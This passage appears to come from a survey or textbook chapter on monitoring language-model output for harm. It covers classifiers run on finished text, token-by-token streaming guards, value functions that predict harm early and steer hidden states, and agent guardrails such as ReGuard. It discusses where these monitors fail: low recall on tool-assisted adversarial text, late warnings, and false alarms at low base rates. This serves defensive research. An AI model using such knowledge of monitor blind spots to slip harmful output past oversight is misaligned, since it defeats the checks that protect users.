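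The follow-up analysis also casts doubt on the gains against contractors. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in the validation set, so it had barely learned from examples of that kind. dmz suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' passages. The small classifier may also have been too weak to recognise some injuries, which a larger model could fix without any progress on reliability. The project is weak evidence against classifiers in general, but it shows that a classifier can have a very low miss rate on random text and still have serious failures that a person can find within an hour.

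### Predicting harm before the model writes it

A classifier that runs on finished text has the most information, but if a chat service shows each token immediately, any harmful text has already been displayed by the time the classifier runs. Waiting for the whole answer before showing it avoids this but delays the response. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the alternative, a streaming guard that judges every token as it appears and blocks the rest of the answer if one is unsafe, and notes that such a guard lacks the tokens still to come. An estimator of future harm is meant to compensate for those missing tokens.

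Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied worst-moment values to this problem. Their state is a hidden state of the language model, the list of numbers that one layer computes for the latest token. The safety margin is 0.5 minus a separate classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. They trained one network with the discounted safety Bellman equation, leaving out the maximum over actions because they wanted to know what the model would do without intervention. They trained a second network on a simpler target, giving every token in an answer the margin of the finished answer.

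On Llama2-7b, the worst-moment network caught 98.5% of offensive answers but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones, compared with 96.0% and 16% for the network trained on final labels. The worst-moment network was more cautious and also warned earlier, on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harm, according to Karnik and Bansal. However, they counted an answer as offensive only if the finished text was offensive. If an answer looked offensive halfway through but acceptable by the end, flagging it would count as a false alarm, even though the worst-moment network had correctly predicted the answer's worst moment, as it was trained to do.

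They also used the value to steer the model. When the value fell below a threshold, they searched for a small change to the hidden state that raised it. On prompts that had led to offensive answers from Falcon-7B, steering with the worst-moment network made 54% of the answers inoffensive, compared with 29% for the final-label network. On Qwen2-1.5B, both networks made about 85% inoffensive. Steering also made the answers less coherent.

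*AERIC* (2026) predicts whether harm will begin within a fixed horizon of H tokens. Its monitor has only 387 trainable parameters and reads hidden states that the language model already computes. It adds evidence that the answer is drifting away from safe replies to the same prompt, and subtracts evidence that the answer is supportive or cautious. The subtraction matters in conversations about distress, where emotional language can make a good reply look dangerous.

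The paper compares this monitor with two classifiers that score finished text, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, and with a streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream. All scores below are AUROCs computed at the end of the answer.

| Monitor | Unsafe dialogue | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.490 | 0.371 |

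AERIC's advantage over the best competitor is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. Both tests concern harm that depends on context, which suits AERIC's design. ShieldGemma's score of 0.371 means it usually ranked harmful advice as safer than harmless advice, which suggests that it detects a different kind of harm. AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed. It slowed the language model by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 217% for WildGuard when it was rerun on the growing answer.

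In a separate test of early warning, AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe calibration examples. AERIC flagged 47% to 74% of answers to harmful requests within 64 tokens, depending on the model and test set. These figures don't measure recall, because some of those answers may have been safe.

*ForeSight* (2026) tries to predict harm even earlier, from the hidden states after the first token. That early, the signal presumably comes mostly from the prompt and from whether the model has started to refuse. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for more text and checks each sentence, since single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. It reports catching 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. That false-alarm rate is less than a third of the worst-moment network's, but the test data differ, so this doesn't prove that *SentGuard*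 beats the value functions. If only one answer in 10,000 were harmful, nearly all the alarms from either *SentGuard* or the worst-moment network would still be false.

A monitor that checks every token also has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently each time, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) lets the operator stop an answer only after k flagged tokens. With k = 2, the chance of a false stop in this example is 9%, but more harmful text gets through before the stop. *PGuard* (2026) supports a different compromise, in which a monitor that needs little compute scores every token and passes only flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about it.

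### When stopping isn't safe

An agent that drives, shops or runs software can reach states where refusing to act is itself dangerous. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained ReGuard, a guardrail that scores an agent's proposed actions and supplies safer ones. ReGuard is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation. It learns, using the discounted safety Bellman equation, from a safety margin based on consequences rather than wording. For a simulated car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping assistant, it is the budget minus the cart total.

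| Policy in the driving task | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| Controller trained on the exact state | 85.2% |
| Model trained on single actions, with labels from that controller | 81.9% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% |
| Model trained on single actions, with labels from a language model | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% |

The second row is important for choosing between classification and value learning. A model trained on one action at a time did slightly better than ReGuard when its labels already accounted for long-term consequences. The same training did badly when the labels came from a language model that had to guess those consequences. This suggests that the value function is mainly useful for producing good labels when nobody can supply them.

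Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a standard safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a recovery policy to it barely helped, because its warnings came too late. But its labels covered only the next step, so this result shows the weakness of a short horizon. They didn't test a classifier trained on labels covering several steps.

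ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail to save the car, because it overestimated how well that policy could recover. In the shopping task, it kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions, the same as GPT-4o without special training. The method also needs a simulator that reliably predicts consequences, which many tasks for language-model agents lack.

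### Distances, labels and adversaries

A shopping budget provides a natural safety margin, but insults have no equivalent. One word can turn a harmless sentence into a harmful one, so the margin may not shrink gradually before the text becomes harmful. Karnik and Bansal use the output of a separate classifier, trained on tweets, as their margin, and they used the same classifier to decide whether their monitor was right. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the monitor predicts that classifier's output, including its mistakes. They acknowledge that misinformation and encouragement of self-harm would need richer measures.

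People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time, though this was better than the 61.65% for a single judgement combining safety and helpfulness. Label errors matter most when harm is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and annotators wrongly mark 1% of harmless answers as harmful, about 99% of the "harmful" labels will be wrong. Labels for whole answers are also harder to use for streaming monitors, because they don't show where the harm begins. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from such labels and gradually refines them into targets for each token.

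The data must also match the model in use. *Kelp* (2025) criticises earlier streaming guards for training and testing only on public datasets, and introduces a benchmark built from outputs of the models the guards are meant to protect. Updating the language model can make even these data out of date, just as changing a robot's policy does to the data for its safety critic.

Hostile users raise the base rate of harmful answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful overall, and a calibrated monitor gives a particular answer a 1% chance of being harmful. Among users for whom one answer in ten is harmful, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 92%. An operator who knew which group a user belonged to could correct for this, but operators usually don't know. Hostile users also have an incentive to look for harmful answers that the monitor misses.
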